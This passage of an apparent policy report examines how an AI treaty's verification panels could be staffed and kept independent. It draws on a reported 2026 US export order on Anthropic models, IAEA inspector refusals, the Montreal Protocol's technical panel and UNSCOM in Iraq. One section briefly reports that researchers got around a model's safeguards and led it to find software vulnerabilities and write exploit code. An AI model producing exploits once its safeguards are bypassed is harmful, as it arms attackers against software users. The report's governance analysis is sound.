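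Even perfectly independent auditors could not yet provide the certainty a treaty would need. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the highest, which Kahn calls "treaty grade", auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that today's best practice reaches only the first level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

### People who leave developers

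The supply of former employees may be growing. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging staff who cared most about safety to resign. If many did, evaluators and treaty bodies would have more candidates with recent inside knowledge. But safety researchers are mostly experts in testing and studying models, so his appeal may not reach many of the engineers who run large training jobs, whom a panel would find hardest to recruit.

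Some people do leave AI developers for non-profits. Devin Kim, who led work at xAI on the tools and research infrastructure for the later stages of training its Grok models, became president of the non-profit CAIS in 2026. But developers can pay far more than non-profits, and Kahn notes that they often hire away the few people who combine technical knowledge with an understanding of governance. Barnes has said that, because of this pay gap, METR's fundraising limits its recruitment. A treaty body would have to offer good salaries and pay people during any cooling-off period it imposed.

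People who leave in protest may have given up a great deal of money, which is good evidence of independence. But they have also said publicly that their former employer is dangerous, so the company's home government could object that they have already made up their minds. Bengio's appeal makes this worse, because a government could treat anyone who resigned after it as a supporter of his campaign, including people who had simply found another job.

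Excluding everyone who has criticised a developer would be a mistake. It would favour people who kept quiet, some of whom may have signed agreements that required it, and it would discourage employees who hope to serve on a panel later from reporting danger. Someone who has publicly said that a particular company broke a particular limit should stay out of that case. A critic who holds only the general view that companies are moving too fast could serve alongside a member who left the industry on good terms, or who is known to be sceptical of the more alarming predictions, and the panel could ask both to sign the reasoning as well as the result.

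## When a state controls access to its experts and models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and lasted 18 days. If a treaty panel had been examining either model at the time, only its US citizens could have continued, however carefully the treaty body had vetted the other members.

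### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, and both are built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

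The US government's order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied under protest, but it could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law, and thought that one narrow trick did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later found in its own tests that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

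Some observers doubted that security was the whole motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". A security researcher thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Whatever the motive, the effect on a panel member who lost access to the model would be the same.

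On 26 June a second letter let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, though Mythos's foreign partners were still waiting for access. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised US government testers expanded early access to future models, with staff and computing power to help them.

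### The legal basis

The government never published the order. The American law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In this letter, the department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets it require a licence where something might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

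The department had never used these powers in this way. Mayer Brown notes that the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggested that such use was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The withdrawal probably leaves the court little to decide, so the government could issue a similar order without knowing whether it is lawful.

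American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). A foreign panel member could not have avoided the June order by working at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

### Two members out of forty

Under the order's original terms, only the American members of an international panel could have examined the models. That would have limited access to two people on the UN's AI panel and two on the EU's, one fewer than the three the EU assigns to each task.

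The UN's nationality cap makes this worse, because under an order like this one it also limits how many panel members can see the evidence. Foreign members might have lost access even if they lived in the United States. American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, which could have exempted some of the panel's foreign professors at American universities, but neither Anthropic's account nor the lawyers' mentions such an exception.

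If the accused company in the dispute between State A and State B were American, the panel's finding would rest on what two citizens of the accused state told their colleagues, who could not check any of it. Even if both were scrupulous, State A would still have good reason to reject a finding that cleared the company.

The order cut off foreign officials. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch the order barred its testers from using the model.

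The second letter is more encouraging for a treaty. It exempted foreign employees of the approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department had restored access for particular groups of foreigners within two weeks, and it could do the same for a panel if a treaty required it.

### A request to keep models from British testers

A government can also restrict access without issuing an order. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, and for the first time excluded the British institute from pre-release testing (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

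An unnamed senior official gave two reasons for the request: the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks.

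No one has described a legal basis for this request, and Anthropic does not seem to have needed one. Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, so a company breaks no rule by stopping. Britain is a close American ally with an experienced testing team, and a panel with Chinese members would probably get less patience. A treaty that banned only formal refusals would not cover a quiet request to a company.

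### Chinese limits on travel

According to UN panel figures reported in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026), the United States controls about 75% of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity and China about 15%. Most disputes under an AI treaty would therefore arise in one of these two countries. China's known restrictions limit its own experts' movement.

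Some of these restrictions are long-standing. China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if the trip could harm national security. For years, the state has limited foreign travel by senior researchers at public institutions, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes.

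The evidence on travel controls at private AI companies comes from anonymous sources. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of data leaks, stolen technology and recruitment by rivals (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). In May 2026, Bloomberg's sources said that government agencies had begun to require approval before foreign travel for people in advanced AI work whom the state considers strategically important, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders do not know whether approval depends on seniority or type of work. China has published no such rule for private AI staff, and the reports do not show how often officials refuse permission.

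Requiring experts to get permission to travel would affect a panel even if the state approved nearly every trip. A Chinese engineer who needs permission for each meeting has a reason to avoid displeasing the officials who will decide on the next one. No question on the EU's declaration form would clearly reveal this tie to the state. A refusal would also be hard to prove, since an expert who was refused could say they were too busy to come.

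The United States also restricts Chinese researchers. In May 2020 Trump suspended entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese postgraduates and researchers linked to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. People attending a short meeting normally travel on other visas, so this measure alone would not keep a panel member out. But it covers some of the scientists China would be most likely to nominate for their technical knowledge, and a visa officer might well consider the same ties when they apply for another visa.

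### Nuclear inspectors need the inspected state's acceptance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long had to let states refuse its inspectors. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the director general proposes each inspector to the state by name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can refuse an inspector, or withdraw its acceptance years later, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose someone else.

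On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in an IAEA statement that they were among its most experienced experts, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Enrichment makes uranium usable in reactors or, at higher levels, in bombs. Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

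The agency still had inspectors to send, and a count of them would have shown only a modest loss, but it could not quickly replace the experience it had lost. An inspector who has visited the same enrichment plant for years remembers how the pipes and machines were connected last time and can see what has changed. A newcomer with the same qualifications has to learn the earlier layout from files.

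According to a diplomat in Vienna, Iran had removed every French and German member of the inspection team, which already had no Americans or Britons (Dawn, 2023). Iran's foreign ministry called the move a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, 2023). Its complaint was about those governments' actions, not any inspector's conduct. In October, however, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the inspectors themselves of having "politically oriented agendas" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

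Grossi condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement permitted it. He asked Iran to reconsider, and he could also propose other names. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The agreement requires the board to consider "appropriate action" but does not define it, so the outcome depends on votes and alliances.

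By that November, the agency and Iran were discussing the inspectors' return. A year later, Iran had agreed only to consider accepting four experienced inspectors. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspection team left. A stronger rule on refusals would hardly have kept inspectors in Iran after the bombing, but it might have kept the most skilled ones at work for most of the two years before.

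### Why states refuse

Governments have serious reasons to keep some foreigners away from their models and records. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Each additional user might misuse it or let it leak. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop an adversary country from stealing their models. A visiting expert could also carry home training methods worth billions of dollars. Iraq raised a similar concern about spying when it accused UN weapons inspectors of passing information to their governments.

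These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. A panel judging the size of a training run may never need to use a model's hacking abilities. Its members could read the logs and chip records on a company-controlled computer, in a room where phones aren't allowed, and leave their notes for a security check. The wish to repair American systems first supports a delay of days or weeks, but not excluding every foreigner permanently. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis, and a treaty panel exists to supply such evidence.

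Refusing a named person is easier to defend. A government may know from secret intelligence that a candidate works for a foreign spy agency, and be unable to explain the refusal without revealing how it knows. A treaty with no right of refusal would force the government to choose between admitting that person and breaking the treaty.

### What a treaty could guarantee

The most important protection would be a right of access for panel members of any nationality. Under American law, this would require the government to issue each expert a standing export licence when they join the roster, long before any dispute. Anthropic would no longer have difficulty checking nationality, because it would be dealing with a few people whose identities it already knew. The duty to provide access should bind both the government and its licensed developers, and it should forbid requests that a company withhold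 anything the panel is entitled to see. A government could still break this promise, but other states would know it had done so.

States could keep a limited right of refusal. For example, each side might strike two names from a proposed panel within five days without giving a reason. Silence would count as consent. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have accepted, treats silence as consent after three months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can turn down inspectors when it receives the list of names, but it cannot remove someone from a team after it has received notice of the inspection. An AI treaty could allow later removal only for misconduct, with the secretariat judging the evidence.

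Limiting the number of inspectors Iran could refuse would not have fully protected the IAEA, because Iran refused inspectors with one particular skill and inspectors of particular nationalities. If only two candidates for an AI panel had run large training jobs, two refusals could leave the panel without that expertise, and every refusal shrinks a small roster. The treaty should therefore require each replacement to have the same expertise as the person refused, and should forbid states from excluding a whole nationality.

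Replacements also have to arrive quickly. If a state had 30 days to answer each proposal, as under the standard nuclear agreement, three refusals in a row would take three months, while the June order lasted only 18 days. The secretariat could name two alternates for each seat at the start, have both sides approve them along with the main members, and require an alternate to begin within three days.

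Experts would also need protection while they travel and afterwards. A 1946 convention protects experts on UN missions from arrest, and from lawsuits or prosecution over what they say and do in their work. In the 1980s, Romania prevented Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was writing a UN report on human rights and young people, from travelling to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that the convention protected him even against his own government. A Chinese or American panel member would need the same protection, but the court's opinion came more than two years after Mazilu was due to present his report. An AI treaty would do better to require states in advance to let their citizens leave the country for panel work.

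Promises about visas are also easy to break. The United States agreed in 1947 to admit people with business at the UN in New York, yet in January 2020 it refused a visa to Iran's foreign minister, who was due to speak at the Security Council. Experts should receive multiple-entry visas when they join the roster, so that no government can delay a case by processing applications slowly. The panel could meet in a third country when its members do not have to visit a site. Video links could help members discuss a case, although few companies would allow confidential logs to leave the building.

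The treaty also has to settle what happens when a state blocks an expert anyway. The nuclear agreement leaves this to the Board of Governors. An AI treaty could make the first consequences automatic:

- If a state stays within its permitted refusals, an alternate takes over and the state suffers no penalty.
- If it blocks an expert in any other way, including one of its own citizens, the panel continues with an alternate. The state can no longer object that the panel's membership is unbalanced.
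- If it leaves the panel without anyone qualified to examine the records, the panel reports that it could not verify compliance. The company's licence for large training runs is suspended until the panel gets access.

The last rule should not presume that the company broke the limit. A government might block access for a real security reason even if the company had done nothing wrong, and an automatic finding of guilt would give states a reason to reject the treaty. Suspending the licence makes the state that caused the delay bear its consequences. A government determined to protect a secret could still accept the suspension, particularly if the disputed run had already finished and the company had the model it wanted.

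## Industry experts under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, let company staff help judge what industry could do, whereas the EU bars them from its AI panel. The states that joined the treaty needed to know how quickly industry could give up chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics factories. Most of the people who knew worked for firms that made or used these chemicals. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) gave many of them seats on its committees. The treaty cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in 15 years, according to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 article by the policy scholar Edward Parson in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

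Earlier attempts to draw on industry's knowledge had gone badly. In 1979 two American studies estimated the most the United States could cut its CFC use, whatever the price. The Rand Corporation put the maximum at 25%, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put it at 50%. Both had surveyed and interviewed industry, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. People who wanted deeper cuts did not know enough about the technology to prove these figures wrong.

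So it was not enough for company experts to take part. Parson argues that their incentives changed in 1987, when the treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs and many people were calling for deeper cuts. A firm that would soon need a replacement for CFCs had a reason to send a good engineer to a committee that was looking for replacements.

The panel's organisers also selected members by employer, recruiting mostly from companies that used the chemicals. At first they excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction. Producers' staff could join from 1990, after the first assessment. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that Mostafa Tolba, the UN official who set up the panel, favoured experts from organisations that had promised to stop using the chemicals.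 Many industry members therefore came from firms that had already decided to change.

### How governments choose the members

TEAP has about 20 members and oversees five technical committees of roughly the same size, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties revised in 2012, governments nominate the panel's members, including the committees' co-chairs, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs then choose the other committee members in consultation with the experts' governments. About half of all members should come from developing countries.

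Members serve in a personal capacity, as on the UN's AI panel, but their employers often cover the cost. In 2004 the treaty's trust fund normally paid travel costs only for experts from developing countries. The others relied on their governments, organisations or companies to pay their travel, and the fund paid hardly anyone for their time.

Every year the panel publishes a list of the expertise it still needs. The May 2026 list, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026), includes polystyrene foam production in India and China, fire suppression in nuclear power plants, and semiconductor manufacturing in East Asia, but nothing for the refrigeration committee, which needs nobody. A government can still nominate a well-connected generalist, but the list lets everyone else see that the nominee doesn't fit. A similar list for an AI treaty might include experience running a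 training job on more than 10,000 chips.

The 2012 revision added detailed rules on conflicts of interest. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, the parties said the panel had to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. The rules still allow much more than the EU's. Members have to declare a job with a chemical company, but the job disqualifies them only from work where a reasonable person would think it significantly impaired their objectivity or gave someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, and neither does the possibility of applying for a job some day, but a pending application does.

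Members renew their declarations every year, and the secretariat publishes them. Members may withhold information for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but they must say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. An AI treaty could use this rule for former staff of AI developers whose confidentiality agreements prevent them from explaining a tie.

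A partially recused member can join the discussion but not the decision, and even a fully recused member may answer colleagues' questions. If a TEAP member refuses to step aside, three-quarters of the other members must vote for recusal. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the other 19, so five colleagues can block the recusal of someone with a serious conflict. The high threshold stops competitors from ganging up on a member, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce.

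The revision gave governments more control over who serves. Under the previous terms, TEAP could nominate its own members after consulting their governments. Now the co-chairs can suggest names, but only governments can nominate members. Under similar rules, a state could keep its best engineers off an AI panel by not nominating them.

### Ending fire drills with halon

Halons are gases that put out fires without damaging electronics, which made them popular in computer rooms, aircraft and military equipment. Thomas Morehouse, who co-chaired the halon committee, was responsible for ending the US Air Force's use of halons. His co-chair, Gary Taylor, also chaired the committee that set halon standards for the National Fire Protection Association, an American safety organisation.

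Andersen and colleagues write that testing and training, rather than firefighting, accounted for 90% of halon emissions. Morehouse and Taylor organised the research and demonstrations that allowed users to stop both. Their other jobs probably helped, since a fire-safety officer would be more willing to give up a familiar test on the advice of people who ran fire-protection systems and wrote the standards for them.

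Electronics experts on the solvents committee addressed another supposed need for halon by documenting that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. The greater danger in a computer room was losing data or interrupting the business, which companies could guard against by keeping copies of their data and spare computers elsewhere. This work helped persuade the parties to end halon production in 1994, two years earlier than for any other ozone-depleting chemical.

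This account comes from people who took part. Stephen Andersen co-chaired TEAP and the solvents committee, so he has a reason to remember their work fondly. But the date when production ended is not in doubt, and Parson, an outside scholar, also found that the panel's estimates of what industry could achieve were usually accurate or slightly cautious. Some uses have lasted much longer, and the parties were still discussing halon in civil aviation in July 2026 (IISD, 2026).

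### Why competitors corrected one another

Companies sent good people because they benefited from taking part. Parson writes that a committee could bring more expertise to a problem than even the largest firm had on its own, with legal protection from antitrust rules. Members learned which substitutes worked and where new markets were opening. They also worked closely with the best engineers from rival firms, whom they would otherwise rarely have met.

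The organisers kept members honest by choosing people whose expertise overlapped but whose interests conflicted. Someone promoting one substitute would sit with people promoting others. Sellers of substitutes all wanted a quick phase-out, but the firms that used the ozone-depleting chemicals would bear the cost of moving too soon. An engineer who exaggerated how ready a new solvent was would have to convince both a competitor who understood the chemistry and a customer who would be using the solvent.

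Narrow questions also helped. A committee might judge whether a product could replace CFCs in a particular use, which experts can test. TEAP doesn't recommend policy or judge the quality of a country's plans.

Parson describes two situations in which the method broke down. When firms thought they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously, and the reports were technically weak. When members expected a judgement to bring large gains or losses to particular firms, they became less willing to share what they knew.

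Governments also pressed industry with bans and taxes, and campaigners embarrassed companies in public, so it is hard to say how much of the 95% cut was due to the committees. Parson's explanation of why members could rely on one another's technical claims is more convincing, because it also accounts for the cases where the method failed.

### The dispute over methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops. Developed countries had to stop using it by 1 January 2005, except for quarantine treatments and "critical uses". A use was critical if losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments applied for critical-use exemptions, and the methyl bromide committee advised the parties on each application.

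The committee was now judging how many tonnes of the gas a particular country's strawberry or tomato growers should get. These growers had little to gain from a phase-out and wanted to keep using it. The parties had also never agreed on what "economically feasible" meant. Experts proposed a cost threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, but the parties couldn't agree on the figure or the approach. The committee's recommendations therefore depended partly on how much money a farmer should be expected to lose, which plant science can't determine.

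Company staff were a small minority on this committee. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists 39 members. At least 21 worked for governments, mostly as researchers, and only two worked for fumigation companies. Eight members lived in the United States, which was seeking large exemptions, and five of those eight worked for its government. One of the five was also the contact person for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule of December 2004 that allowed critical uses to continue.

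Members who had helped prepare an application had to stay out of all discussion of it. But a member whose only connection with the application was working for the authority that submitted it could take part fully. A member who was merely a citizen of the applicant country did not have to declare anything.

Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against methyl bromide, reports in *Methyl Bromide in Montreal* that other countries resisted American demands for larger exemptions at a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004. The parties then ordered a review of the committee's procedures. The secretariat collected their proposals on conflicts of interest in *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004), which shows that different parties were worried about different people's conflicts.

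| Country | Whom the proposed rule would have covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Employees of the government making the application | Speak only when asked |
| Poland | Employees of the authority making the application, and the applicant country's citizens, especially staff of its other ministries | Speak only when asked |
| United States | People working for interests that an exemption could harm, and people advising their governments on negotiations | Speak only when asked |
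| Canada | People with financial interests or a role in developing national positions | Possible suspension by the parties |

The American proposal would have restricted people who worked for sellers of alternatives. These people were among the most likely to challenge a weak application. The proposal would also have restricted some of the United States' own officials.

The members and the governments also disagreed about assumptions. The committee sometimes recommended less gas than a country had requested, for instance because it assumed growers could cover fields with plastic film that lets very little gas escape. The United States asked what these assumptions were and why the committee thought they were feasible. At the parties' meeting in Prague that November, American officials called the conclusions "arbitrary", according to Pesticide Action Network. The parties accepted the committee's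 recommendations but agreed to consider larger exemptions for 2006.

In Prague the parties also adopted new procedures, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. The committee had to explain every cut, cite evidence that alternatives worked in similar conditions, and say why it treated similar applications differently. A government could send more information and have its application reassessed. The committee also had to submit its standard assumptions to the parties for approval every year.

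The duty to explain cuts was a clear improvement, because a government could now point to the evidence it disputed. Annual approval was riskier, because it gave governments that wanted exemptions a say in the standards for judging those exemptions. The parties could not agree in Prague on a new declaration form. In 2006 they widened the duty of disclosure to cover government as well as business interests (*Decision XVIII/19*), and full recusal rules followed in 2012.

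The exemptions shrank despite the dispute. The American application for 2010 came to 15.7% of the country's 1991 level, according to the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. But it still covered 15 crops or uses five years after the phase-out date.

### Would rival AI developers check one another?

Chemical companies could make money from the phase-out of CFCs by selling substitutes. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that CFCs were one chemical among many for their producers, whereas an oil company has little left without oil. A frontier AI developer is more like the oil company, because a limit on training restricts its main product.

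Some AI companies might still benefit from a limit on computation, since a developer that gets better results from less computation would gain an advantage. Others might accept a limit if it also applied to their competitors. Parson makes a similar point about industries with few firms, where the first firm to adopt a costly measure loses business but all of them could adopt it together at little cost.

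The balance between users and sellers of substitutes would be harder to recreate for AI. Frontier developers compete fiercely, but under a limit on computation they would all prefer a generous way of counting it, such as one that leaves out abandoned runs. A committee made up only of their staff might agree on such a rule unanimously. A committee would also need people with a reason to object, such as staff of companies that train small models, and people with the knowledge to do so, such as independent evaluators.

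TEAP also never had to decide whether a named company had broken a rule. In the dispute between State A and State B, the accused company could lose its licence and its customers could move to a competitor after a finding of breach. In Parson's account, large gains and losses like these made experts stop sharing information. The methyl bromide committee came closest to this work when it judged individual applications, and its members and methods came under attack.

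Competition could still expose some false claims. Suppose the accused company says its chips ran at only 29% of their peak because of a faulty network. An engineer at a rival that uses the same chips would know how long such faults usually last and which repair records they leave. The engineer would also have a motive to exaggerate, so the panel should rely only on evidence that others can check, such as a gap in the repair log, and not on the engineer's opinion that 29% "looks wrong".

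A competitor from the accused company's own country would often be the most useful critic. If one Chinese developer criticized another, State A could hardly dismiss the criticism as too lenient, and State B could not dismiss it as foreign hostility. But the Chinese government might tell both companies to say the same thing, and a rival of any nationality might learn trade secrets from the logs.

Company experts would be most useful before any company is accused. A standing committee modelled on TEAP could decide which logs developers must keep, how to count abandoned runs, and what utilisation is normal for each kind of chip. Developers could give their own utilisation figures to the secretariat in confidence, and the secretariat would show the committee only the range. Because low utilisation makes a training run look smaller, developers would be tempted to report low figures, so the secretariat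 would have to check some figures against original records. The parties could then approve the committee's standards, as the ozone treaty's parties did for methyl bromide, but ban changes to them during a case. Once a dispute began, company engineers could answer the panel's questions but not vote.

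## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and sanctions experts on North Korea

A government can have as much at stake in an expert's findings as a company can. The UN Security Council has twice relied on experts from governments with such a stake, first to find Iraq's banned weapons and later to track violations of its sanctions on North Korea. The inspectors in Iraq knew their subject and started quickly, but the United States kept some of what their listening equipment picked up. The North Korea experts included citizens of all the rival powers, and their work ended when one of those powers vetoed its renewal.

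### Weapons experts on loan

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied, and left nuclear weapons to the IAEA, which already employed people who understood uranium enrichment. Most people involved expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year. It had no staff of its own and no approved budget, so it had to ask governments for staff.

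Few governments could supply the best candidates, because few had ever made chemical or biological weapons. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, notes that people with hands-on experience of producing the agents in bulk and putting them into weapons are scarce and come from very few states. Engineers who have run large AI training jobs are similarly scarce, though they work for companies rather than armies.

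Most of UNSCOM's professional staff were seconded and paid by their own governments. Ewen Buchanan, its spokesman, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that a colleague at the British Foreign Office had offered him the job and added "we'll pay you for it". The UN paid for secretaries and other support staff, and gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and local costs. Governments also donated equipment, including protective suits from France, computers from Britain, laboratory equipment from the United States and helicopter support from Germany. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who first chaired UNSCOM, complained that he had to spend much of his time raising money.

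In return, UNSCOM got skilled staff quickly. Its first team reached Iraq within two months, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that many countries offered their best experts in the early years. The inspectors supervised the destruction of large quantities of chemical weapons and found enough evidence of a biological programme to make Iraq admit to parts of it. Ordinary UN recruitment would probably not have filled the posts by then.

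UNMOVIC writes that countries later tended to lend less experienced people. Each government also decided when its experts were available, so UNSCOM often could not send the same inspector back to a site, and new inspectors spent much of their time learning about the site and the people who ran it.

### Iraq counts the Americans

In a letter of October 1997, the Government of Iraq barred Americans from all UNSCOM activity inside the country and gave those already there a week to leave. The news agency IPS reported at the time that about a dozen of UNSCOM's roughly 100 inspectors and other experts in the region were American. At least 1,000 more experts made short visits each year, and UNSCOM did not disclose how many of them were American. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, pointed out at a press conference that Iraq's list of "Americans" to expel included people from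 Britain, Canada and Denmark (United Nations, 1997).

Iraq had a better case in January 1998, when it stopped cooperating with a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer. A British minister confirmed in Parliament that nine of the team's 16 members were American, five British, one Australian and one Russian (Hansard 1998). The minister added that the team was part of a larger operation of 44 people from 17 nations, and that UNSCOM's chairman, not Iraq, had the authority to decide its composition.

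Both sets of figures were accurate, but Iraq's covered the people who would enter its most sensitive buildings. A body can be diverse overall and still send citizens of two countries to the most sensitive sites.

### Listening to Saddam Hussein's guards

UNSCOM itself approved the first eavesdropping. By 1995 it had concluded that the forces guarding President Saddam Hussein were also hiding evidence of his weapons. Ritter proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekeus agreed in 1996. The inspectors took the recordings out of Iraq by hand to be decoded in Britain, Israel and the United States.

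The fullest account of what happened next is a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's mailing-list post *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that relayed Iraqi communications by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. American officials said this removed a danger to the inspectors carrying the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out so that it alone would control the results.

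UNSCOM then saw much less. Israel had returned complete transcripts, while the NSA sent only partial ones. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to read them. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, but UNSCOM could not check this on its own. At one point its staff were so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

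On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. Butler replied, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). American officials called any intelligence they had received a by-product of the inspectors' mission, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). A day later they confirmed the radio operation. They also argued that UN resolutions had asked states to help UNSCOM with intelligence, as *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (Arms Control Today) reports. Such a request justifies giving information to the inspectors, but not using their access to collect information for Washington.

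A more serious allegation followed on 2 March, when the Washington Post reported that American technicians who installed a video link for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras in 1996 had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi military commanders. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that UNSCOM had not known about the operation, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

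The evidence for the radio intercepts is stronger than the evidence for the hidden antennas. American officials admitted the intercepts, while the newspaper cited unnamed officials and documents for the antennas. Ritter also claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News, citing the New York Times, reported that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

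These reports made it very hard for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, although they had not driven it out. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Diplomats were soon saying that the inspection system might not survive (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). In February 1999, Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Russia called for the commission's abolition, and the Council replaced it in December 1999.

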